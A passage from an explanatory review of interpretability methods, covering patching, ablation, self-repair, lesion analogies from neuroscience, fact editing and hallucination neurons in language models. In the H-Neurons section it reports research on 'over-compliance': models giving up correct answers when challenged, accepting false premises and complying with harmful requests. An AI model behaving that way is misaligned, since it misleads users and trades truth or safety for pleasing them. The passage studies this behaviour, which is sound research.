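In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to Qwen3-Omni, a model that can answer questions about recordings. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, which enter a 48-layer transformer as audio tokens before the written question. Fan and colleagues divided the layers into early, middle (layers 17 to 38) and late bands. They took these bands from a study of text models rather than choosing them from their own results.

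| Method | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the audio tokens, 10 clips | Restored 10 answers in the early band, 9 in the middle and 0 in the late band | The model uses the sound, and the answer no longer depends on the audio tokens by the late band |
| Deleting one layer at a time, 40 clips | The entry layer cost 65 points of accuracy, any interior layer at most 10 | The entry layer is necessary, but no single interior layer is |
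| Logit lens, 73 wrong answers from text captions | The wrong answer took over at a median of 12 percent of depth | Wrong answers often become readable early |

For the patching experiment, Fan and colleagues used clips that the model answered correctly with the real audio but incorrectly with the audio features set to zero. They copied activations from the real-audio run into the zeroed run, one band at a time. Patching recovered 95.7 percent of the logit difference in the early band, 89.1 percent in the middle band and 4.8 percent in the late band.

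The design almost guaranteed that patching the early band would succeed. Audio tokens come before the question, so they cannot receive information from it. Once they have clean activations in the early band, the later layers compute clean activations at those tokens too. The question tokens can then attend to them, much as if the researchers had given the recording back to the model. So this result doesn't show that the answer arises in the early band.

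The middle and late bands are more informative. In the middle-band experiment, the question's tokens had no access to the real sound in the early layers, but they could still collect enough of it from layer 17 onwards. Patching in the late band came too late for them to do this. Patching the text tokens in the middle band also restored nine answers, which suggests that the information had reached them by the end of that band. Fan and colleagues say that the method "localizes coarsely". With only ten clips, the difference between nine and ten successes is not meaningful, and the true success rate in the late band could be as high as 31 percent.

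Logit lens results at the same audio tokens differed from the patching results. In the early band, the lens identified the right answer about as well with silence as with the real recording (38 versus 41 percent, adjusted for unequal numbers of each option). In the late band, it did clearly better with the real recording than with silence (48.9 versus 34.7 percent). Patching restored every answer in the early band and none in the late band. The model could therefore use the sound at these tokens in layers where the lens detected little of it, and had stopped using it there by the late band, where the lens still detected it.

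Deleting a layer tests something different from patching it. Apart from the entry layer, the average change in performance from deleting one layer was within one point of zero in every band. The model may still need its interior layers, because the others may compensate when only one is missing. The late layers can also matter even though patching failed in the late band. On one clip, deleting the last layer stopped the model from giving a valid answer.

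Fan and colleagues' claim that "hallucinations are born early" comes from the logit lens alone. They replaced the recordings with the model's own written captions and studied 73 clips that the model then got wrong. In one case, the model recognised a lion from its roar but answered "wolf" when it had only the caption. The wrong answer typically took over around layer 6, and did so within the early band in 46 of the 73 clips.

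There are several reasons to doubt that these errors begin there. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that lens readings from early layers are "noisy by construction", and noise can make a wrong answer appear to take the lead earlier than it does. If every layer's reading were an independent coin toss between the right and the wrong answer, the wrong one would lead at the first layer in half the clips. Correct answers also first become readable at about 12 percent of depth, so an early appearance is not specific to errors. In these clips, the caption had also left out the decisive sound, so the error arguably began when the model wrote the caption, before layer 1 of the run that produced the wrong answer.

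The patching experiment cannot support the claim either, because it compared real audio with zeroed audio and did not include the captions. If anything, it suggests that a wrong answer can still change fairly late, since clean activations from layer 17 onwards corrected nine of the ten wrong answers. A better test would pair each failed caption with a version of the same length that mentions the missing sound. Copying the caption's activations at successive depths, and then the question's, would show how late the model can still change its answer.

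### Choosing a clean run for a failure

Researchers studying a correct answer can create the corrupted run themselves, but those studying a failure already have the wrong run and need to find a clean one, which should be a similar case that the model gets right. Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two cases, so the choice of clean run determines what researchers can find.

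Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the ones that detect a question about political leaders, because those do the same thing in both runs.

For a model that completes "Australia's capital city is" with "Sydney", a researcher could choose among several clean runs:

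| Clean run | What differs | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Australia's parliament sits in" (Canberra) | The relation | How the model uses "capital city" or "parliament" to select an answer |
| "France's capital city is" (Paris) | The country | How information about the country reaches the answer |
| "Australia's capital town is" (Canberra, if the model gets it right) | One word | How the wording changes the answer |

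The first pair keeps the country and the correct answer the same, but the model may reach "Canberra" by a different route, such as a strong association between Canberra and parliament. A successful patch would then bypass the error without showing where it starts. As in the earlier example, this pair also cannot test the token "Australia".

The second pair can test that token, but a complete patch would make the model answer "Paris", which is also wrong for Australia. This test shows how the model looks up capitals, not why this lookup fails. The third pair is the closest match, but such pairs exist only for errors that depend on wording. If the model answers "Sydney" however the question is phrased, the researcher has to use another relation or country, which gives a weaker comparison.

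A control can show whether a patch corrects the model's reasoning or only supplies the answer. Suppose copying layer 14's output at the final token from the "parliament" run changes "Sydney" to "Canberra". The researcher can repeat the patch using activations from "Canada's parliament sits in", which the model completes with "Ottawa". If the Australian question still produces "Canberra", the copied activations probably carried general information about seats of government. If it produces "Ottawa", the activations carried a city name the model had already retrieved, and the researcher should look for the error before layer 14.

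## What ablation and lesions show about a layer

Patching can show that a layer's activations are enough to change an answer, but it doesn't always show that the layer is necessary. To test whether it is, researchers ablate the layer and check what the model can no longer do. Neurologists have reasoned this way about brain damage since the 1860s, when Paul Broca linked loss of speech to injuries in the left frontal lobe.

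### Brain damage and necessity

If people with damage to a brain region lose an ability, they probably needed that region for it. The deficit is more informative when other abilities survive. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with damage confined to the brain's language areas struggle with sentences but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and infer what others are thinking. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. However, sentences might just be harder than arithmetic, so that any brain damage would affect language first. Patients with the opposite pattern, poor arithmetic but intact language after damage elsewhere, would rule this out. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation.

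The same logic applies to layers. Suppose a researcher removes two layers in turn and measures the share of right answers:

| | Questions with "not" | Questions about facts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 80% |
| Layer 3 removed | 50% | 78% |
| Layer 14 removed | 79% | 45% |

The result for layer 14 makes it unlikely that negation is simply the more fragile skill, a possibility that the result for layer 3 alone would leave open. The table still doesn't show what layer 3 does with "not", or whether that layer causes the errors the intact model makes.

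Natural brain damage is also hard to interpret because strokes follow arteries and so tend to destroy the same neighbouring regions together. Researchers usually map a deficit one voxel at a time, comparing patients who have damage there with patients who don't. A region unrelated to the deficit can then look critical because the strokes that damage it also damage the region that matters.

In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) measured this error using scans of 581 stroke patients. For each of 90,469 voxels, they pretended that damage to it caused a deficit, labelled the patients accordingly and ran the standard analysis. On average, the centre of the region the analysis identified was 15.7 millimetres from the true location, far enough to fall in a different lobe. The errors tended to follow the arteries, so studying more patients would only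 reproduce them.

In another simulation, damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal, usually caused the deficit. The analysis placed the centre of the deficit in the temporal lobe instead, while a classifier that considered all voxels together found both areas. An earlier study had also located spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space, in the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues say damage to two other areas could have produced that result, but they do not claim to know where neglect originates.

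In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) replied to critics that stroke researchers need a multivariate method even when a function has a single location. Later simulations in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* support this, since methods that test one voxel at a time implicated several areas even when only one mattered. But these voxel-by-voxel methods are still the most popular, according to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*.

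A researcher can delete one layer of a network and leave its neighbours' weights intact, whereas the brain regions a stroke damages depend on which artery is blocked. Deleting a layer still changes the input to every later layer, and experiments on songbirds show how misleading such a change can be.

### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

An adult zebra finch sings a fixed song that it learned when young. HVC, a brain area that probably generates the song's timing, receives input from a smaller area called Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were disrupted and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the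 disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

Five birds sang again two days after the researchers destroyed Nif, even though it had looked necessary for song. Their songs were much the same as before, and they had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned them by practising.

To find out what had happened in HVC, the team recorded its activity while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where this worked, HVC activity dropped immediately and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the next few days, and the song was back to normal by the second day. HVC could apparently produce the song without Nif, but it needed time to adjust to the sudden loss of input.

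Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, gave a similar result. Silencing their motor cortex severely disrupted this skill. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

Otchy and colleagues distinguish permissive brain areas, whose activity other areas need in order to work normally, from instructive ones, which supply information or computation that a behaviour depends on. Silencing either kind can stop the behaviour immediately.

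Ablating a layer is closer to injecting the drug than to destroying the area, because the model's weights stay fixed during the test and later layers can't adjust to the missing input. A researcher could let them adjust by continuing to train the damaged model briefly on text unrelated to the task. If the ability returned, the layer was probably permissive. The text should be unrelated because otherwise the model might relearn the task. Otchy and colleagues excluded that possibility by testing birds that had not practised.

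But recovery doesn't prove that the damaged part was unimportant. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons inside HVC itself. Ten days later the song was unrecognisable, yet it eventually recovered. The way neurons are silenced also matters. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used light to manipulate Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time in four birds, and found no measurable change in the accuracy of their song. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of these light-based methods, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects. He told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture.

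### What to put in a component's place

Later layers always read a vector, so removing a component from a network means choosing a value to replace its output. Suppose that one number in a component's output is 9, 10 or 11 depending on the prompt, and that later layers work properly only if it is close to 10. The researcher has at least four options:

| Ablation | Replacement | What the model loses |
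|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information about the prompt and the constant 10 |
| Mean | 10, the average over many prompts | The information about the prompt |
| Resample | 9, 10 or 11, taken from another prompt | The information about the prompt, with possibly wrong information in its place |
| Optimised | The constant that harms performance least, perhaps 9.8 | As little as a constant allows |

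Zero ablation could ruin the model's answers even if the difference between 9 and 11 never affected them. The layer would look necessary, but only in the sense that Nif is necessary for song. Mean ablation avoids this problem here but can cause a similar one elsewhere. If a component outputs only 0 or 20, its mean of 10 is a value that later layers have never received.

Resample ablation is activation patching from an unrelated prompt. It uses outputs that the component produces on real prompts, although they may not fit the rest of the run. Results depend on which prompt the researcher draws, so the researcher needs to average them over several prompts. In optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, the researcher replaces the component's output with the constant that harms performance least. If even that constant damages performance, the model must be using how the component's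 output varies between prompts.

The name of a method does not always make clear what a study did. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes its procedure as mean ablation, but it replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on all the tokens the head can read. The head still gathers information from the current prompt, but it no longer gives some tokens more weight than others. This procedure would not affect a head that normally spreads its attention evenly, even if the model depended on the information that head gathered.

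### How later layers hide the damage

A layer can raise an answer's score directly, by writing to the residual stream, or indirectly, by influencing later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct effect with the total effect, which is the change in the answer's score after ablating the layer and letting later layers respond. The study used resample ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 1,209 factual prompts.

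For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. MLPs in later layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation.

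In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Compensation that large can make a less important layer look more important than another. If one layer contributes 3 points and later layers restore 70 percent of them, ablating it lowers the score by only 0.9 points. Ablating a layer that contributes 1 point, with no compensation, lowers the score by 1 point.

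The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92 percent of its variance. This measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the score it restored. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLPs that lowered the score less than before the ablation, so little of it came from another component taking over the job. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

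Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as:

*self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect*

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. Researchers found it in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

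Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it:

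*change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

If the original score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

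The replacement value matters here too. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank for 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been increasing that score. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed.

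Some of the remaining self-repair came from a small number of neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the correct token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their view, what looks like repair comes from counterweights that already operate in the intact model, like the neuron that subtracts 0.7. They describe a component's response as a straight line:

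*response = own part + γ × λ*

Here λ is the size of the dose, and the slope γ is a gain that the component has before any ablation. A backup that switched on only when another component failed would produce a jump instead of a straight line. On a fact-judging task, 68 of 81 later directions followed a straight line across four models from the Gemma, Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

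These results fit well with the earlier evidence from McGrath and colleagues, who also found roughly linear effects. But they cover only two tasks, and 13 directions and three heads did not follow the law, so other mechanisms remain possible. Evidence from other recent models is less direct. In the audio study, Qwen3-Omni tolerated the loss of any one interior layer, which could be due to compensation or to individual layers mattering little on their own.

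### Two pathways that are each enough

Ablation can fail even without any compensation. Take a simplified version of the Sydney example, with attention head A in layer 14 and head B in layer 16. When the question asks for Australia's capital, each copies "Sydney" to the final token, written as 1. The model answers "Sydney" if at least one of them does so, and "Canberra" otherwise:

| Run | A | B | Answer |
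|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital" prompt | 1 | 1 | Sydney |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | Sydney |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | Sydney |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | Canberra |
| "Parliament" prompt | 0 | 0 | Canberra |
| A copied in from the "capital" run | 1 | 0 | Sydney |
| B copied in from the "capital" run | 0 | 1 | Sydney |

Ablating the two heads one at a time suggests that neither matters, but patching them one at a time into the "parliament" prompt shows that each can produce the error. Both measurements are correct, because each head is sufficient for the error but not necessary. Philosophers call such a case overdetermined.

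*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this kind of case to separate the effect of an intervention from the origin of an error. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the right kind would leave only one possible value for it. The effects of removing head A and of patching it in are both identifiable. For example, anyone who removes A on this prompt will find an effect of exactly zero. The origin of the error is not identifiable, because an explanation that includes only A reproduces the error, and so does one that includes only B. More prompts of the same kind won't decide between them, because both explanations fit every prompt.

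In another possible network, B stays at 0 unless A fails, and only then copies "Sydney". Removing either head alone again leaves the answer unchanged. But copying B's output from the intact "capital" run into the "parliament" run has no effect, because that output is 0, while copying A's output still produces "Sydney". It is therefore reasonable to say that A causes the error and B is only a backup. Recording what each head writes before and after an ablation can resolve some cases that ablation scores alone cannot.

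### Removing several components at once

One reply to the identifiability argument is that the two-pathway table already contains the answer. Removing both heads stops the error, so the correct explanation is "A or B", and identifiability is a problem only for someone who insists on a single location.

Neuroscientists have used joint interventions in the same way. Monkeys can move their eyes using either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. According to *Methods matter*, permanent damage to one disrupts eye movements only temporarily, while damage to both has lasting effects.

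In the earlier example of mice waiting to move, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to silence part of the premotor cortex on one side or both (*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*). Hu and colleagues describe three ways the brain might maintain the planning activity there. If each side worked alone, a silenced side should not recover its activity. If each side constantly needed the other, silencing one should disrupt both. If either side could maintain the plan and pass it to the other, a silenced side should recover as long as the other was still working. The activity recovered during the wait when the researchers had silenced one side but not when they had silenced both, which fits the third account best.

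Ablating components together is difficult because there are so many combinations. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and about 4.3 billion subsets. With 1,024 attention heads, there are 523,776 pairs. Researchers can reduce the work by ablating one component, noting which later ones change their contribution, and then ablating those as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) focuses on recovering such backups. This shortcut works for a backup that switches on, but not for heads A and B in the table, because neither changes when the other is ablated.

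Another approach combines the results of many joint lesions into one score per component. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes a method based on the Shapley value, which divides credit among the players in a game. The method starts with every component removed and restores them in random order. Each component's score is the average change it makes when restored. In the two-pathway network, whichever head is restored first produces the error and the second adds nothing, so each head scores 0.5.

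This is better than the two zeros from single ablations, but the score is the same whether either head alone can cause the error or both are required. If both are required, the second head restored gets all the credit, so each again averages 0.5. The repairs differ, because disabling one head is enough when the error requires both, but not when either can cause it alone. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to look at the individual ablations behind the score.

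A coarser description can also avoid this problem. If the researcher treats layers 14 to 16 as one unit, that unit is both necessary and sufficient for the error, and the researcher no longer has to decide whether the error begins in A or B. Méloux and colleagues consider this approach promising, but point out that existing methods for finding such descriptions still produce several incompatible ones for the same network. The unit also has to be small to be informative. If the two heads were in layers 3 and 28, a continuous band containing both would cover most of the model. Because the whole model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, finding that such a wide band is necessary and sufficient for the error would reveal little about where the error begins.

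### Testing language units against random ones

Ablation is particularly useful for checking a component that another method has singled out. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, found two heads in the first layer that concentrated their attention about equally. Only one of them had a large effect when removed, a difference that a statistic on attention weights would have missed.

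AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same idea to thousands of units at once. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, a short scan that compares the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. The researchers gave language models the same test, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 items long. They recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's "language network" was the set of units, from any layer, that responded much more strongly to sentences than to made-up words.

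They then ablated these units in ten models and tested the models on three language benchmarks. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units, using three random sets per model. Removing the top 0.125 percent, about 164 units in the Llama model, lowered average performance by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1 percent of the language units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed.

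The design avoids several errors described earlier. The localizer sentences were separate from the benchmarks, so the researchers did not select and test the units on the same data. The comparison with random units shows that the damage depended on which units were removed, not just on how many. However, units that respond strongly to sentences may also have unusually large activations, and removing large activations could disrupt a model whatever their function. Random units with activations of similar size would be a better control.

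The approach worked less consistently for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic, then tested whether ablating the selected units hurt performance most on difficult maths problems. It did in three of ten models. For reasoning about other people's beliefs, they found specialised units in four of ten. They used only one benchmark for each ability. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so larger models might give different results.

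The experiment also doesn't establish that the language units serve only language. A person with severe aphasia may still be able to do sums on paper, but a text model that can no longer understand sentences fails every task presented in sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest extending the work to models that accept images or sound. If such a model could no longer judge grammar but could still solve a puzzle presented entirely in pictures, it would show the single dissociation that text-only models cannot provide.

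## Whether the located layer is the right place for a repair

Many researchers look for the layer behind a failure because they hope to repair the model there. If a false fact is stored in layer 6, it seems sensible to edit layer 6. Researchers can test this idea by checking whether edits work better in the layers where localization finds a fact than in other layers.

### Editing facts at different layers

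In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in, and applied causal tracing to each one. They added noise to the input, restored the clean activations in one group of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability each group recovered. For many facts, the group that recovered the most was outside the early-to-middle layers that researchers usually edit.

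Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers. Their main method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced together with causal tracing. It changes one matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as Sweden for the university. They scored each edit like this:

*rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)*

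A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model became certain of the new answer. ROME averaged 0.99 at layer 6, its default for this model, and more than 0.96 at every other layer except the last.

If tracing could guide editing, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to rewrite there. Instead, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. A regression compared how well the edited layer and the tracing effect predicted the rewrite score:

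| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this result may arise because nearly every edit succeeds, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. Changing the last MLP's output at the university's name can't affect the final token, because no later attention layer carries the change there.

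But the result also held where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to one layer or five. They also tried other editing goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite a noisy input. Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in success on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percent.

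Tracing helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite noise, the task that most resembles tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with a different localization method. Hase and colleagues caution that larger models and other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

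### Why an edit elsewhere can work

In the residual stream, one layer's output can outweigh another's. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 to the score of "Sydney", and an edit makes layer 10 add 8 to the score of "Canberra". The model now answers "Canberra", although layer 6's output is unchanged.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. They do not test this hypothesis, and they point out a problem with it. Swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

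Their result is compatible with tracing being accurate, because tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Tracing also helped identify which token to target. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on that token than on others. However, a tracing peak is a poor reason to edit one layer instead of another. Nor is a successful edit good evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

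Location may matter more for unlearning, where developers want a model to lose private or dangerous information. The rewrite score depends only on the model's output, so the edit at layer 10 could get a perfect score. But layer 6 would still write "Sydney" into the stream, where a probe could read it and an unusual question might lead the model to reveal it. The erasure experiments cannot show whether this happens, because Hase and colleagues also judged them by the model's answers.

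### Weakening layers that reverse the previous one

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) conclude that hallucinations tend to originate in deeper layers. Their method, DeLask, weakens some of these layers while the model writes. After each layer, it uses the logit lens to calculate how the word probabilities have changed since the previous layer. It then calculates the cosine similarity between this change and the one before it. The similarity is 1 if the two changes have the same direction and −1 if they have opposite directions.

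If the similarity falls below a threshold, DeLask mixes the streams from before and after the layer:

*new stream = α × stream after the layer + (1 − α) × stream before the layer*

DeLask multiplies the output of each layer it selects by α. The formula for α is meant to weaken a layer more when the reversal is stronger, but with the best reported settings α always lies between 0.497 and 0.5, so DeLask roughly halves the output of every selected layer.

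A layer that reverses the previous layer's change can also be correcting an error. Suppose one layer moves 0.3 of the probability from "Canberra" to "Sydney" and the next moves 0.2 back. The similarity between the two changes is −1, so DeLask would weaken the second layer, even though it was undoing part of the error.

On LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose from 39.7 to 41.7 percent on one version of TruthfulQA, from 71.6 to 72.7 percent on trivia and from 54.9 to 55.4 percent on maths problems. The TruthfulQA gain was about 16 of 817 questions, and 41.7 percent was the best result among the settings tried on that benchmark. The gain is hard to trust because another setting, which changed α by little more than 0.001 at most, gave accuracy 1.4 points lower.

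Li and colleagues compared DeLask with four other methods for reducing hallucinations and tried starting it at different depths. Starting at layer 4 instead of 16 cut accuracy on the maths problems to 37.2 percent, so weakening early layers does more harm. But they did not try weakening randomly chosen layers from the same deep range, which would have tested whether reversals identify the right layers to weaken. They also found that removing certain deeper layers could raise accuracy. Those layers may only have amplified errors from earlier ones, as layer 21 does in the Sydney example.

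### Steering with directions from different depths

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether a description matches an image. Some descriptions contained one wrong word, and volunteers had 15 seconds to find it. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of five people found it, and elusive if most people missed it or took a long time.

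For each kind of error, they computed candidate directions at every layer by subtracting the average activation for correct descriptions from the average for false ones. Using separate validation data, they chose the direction whose removal reduced errors most without changing the model's behaviour much on correct descriptions. They excluded the last tenth of the layers, and the chosen directions came from 64 to 81 percent of the way through the models.

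Directions from the middle and late layers generally worked best, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers represent hallucination more strongly. But they removed each direction from the residual stream at every layer, regardless of where they had found it. The comparison therefore shows which layers yield useful directions, but it doesn't show at which layers removing them has its effect. Removing the same direction from one layer at a time would test that.

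The effects were large but differed between models. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, removing the direction for obvious errors lowered the average probability of a wrong judgement on such errors by 35.3 percentage points and raised that of a right one by 32.8 points. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probability of a wrong judgement fell by 32.1 points, but that of a right one rose by only 5.8. Most of the remaining probability shifted to the answer "Uncertain", which is safer than a false answer but doesn't show that the model now detects the error.

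Pang and colleagues did not report removing random directions as a control. The final results also don't clearly separate the two kinds of error, because in each of the three models, one direction worked better than the other on both kinds.

### Silencing neurons that predict hallucination

A smaller target might allow a more precise repair. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP neurons that predict hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the MLP's whole output. They then trained a classifier that sets most weights to zero and selected the neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand.

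In Mistral-7B, these neurons detected hallucinations on trivia questions with 78.4 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent for the same number of random neurons. The researchers then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests.

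Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They used random neurons as a control for detection but not for this intervention. They trace the neurons' origin to a stage of training, not to a layer. The same neurons already predicted hallucination in the models before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

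Two later studies also silenced random neurons for comparison and measured factual errors directly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately for six subjects, including law, finance and science, and silenced them in three models. Silencing them changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and silencing random neurons changed almost nothing. They conclude that the selected neurons are markers of hallucination, but that changing so few neurons is not enough to control it.

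Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect, but in the wrong direction for a repair:

| Intervention | Accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on trivia | Accuracy of MedGemma 4B on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons silenced | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

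Silencing the supposed hallucination neurons made both models slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues regard this as evidence that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of the random control, but their significance test compared the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the control. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the supposed hallucination neurons were silenced and by 1.4 points when the intervention was on random neurons.

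They also found that the selected neurons were not unique. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with other neurons' activity. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, this kind of classifier tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and drop the rest. Retraining the classifier on resampled data produced sets of neurons that only partly overlapped. A different sample could therefore have led researchers to name different neurons and propose a different repair.

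These results don't contradict the finding about over-compliance, because a neuron could affect how readily a model gives in to a user without affecting how many facts it gets right. But they show that neurons can predict an error well without being useful for preventing it.

### Leverage and origin

A component has leverage over a failure if changing it changes how often the failure occurs. It is the origin if the failure begins there. The two can differ, as in Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine-producing cells in the substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain. Surgeons can relieve tremor and stiffness by implanting electrodes in the nearby subthalamic nucleus, even though the cell loss did not begin there.

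A repair to a language model can work in the same way. It may block a false fact after an earlier layer has retrieved it, or make the model answer "Uncertain" more often whatever caused the error. Random controls can show that editing a particular layer or neuron has an unusually large effect, but errors from many sources might still pass through it. Someone who only wants fewer false answers can ignore the origin and choose the layer where edits work best on validation questions. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, validation performance was a far better guide than tracing.

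### Brain maps and stimulation targets

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they use brain maps to decide where to stimulate, whether with a magnetic coil outside the head (transcranial magnetic stimulation) or with implanted electrodes (deep brain stimulation). Some researchers choose targets with lesion network mapping, a method from 2015 that tries to explain why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. They place each patient's lesion on a connectivity map from about a thousand healthy people, find the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at that location, and combine the results across patients. A region that appears repeatedly becomes a candidate for stimulation.

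In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method produces much the same map for almost any condition. They showed that its standard version reduces to a simple sum:

*lesion network map = sum of the connectivity rows for all damaged regions*

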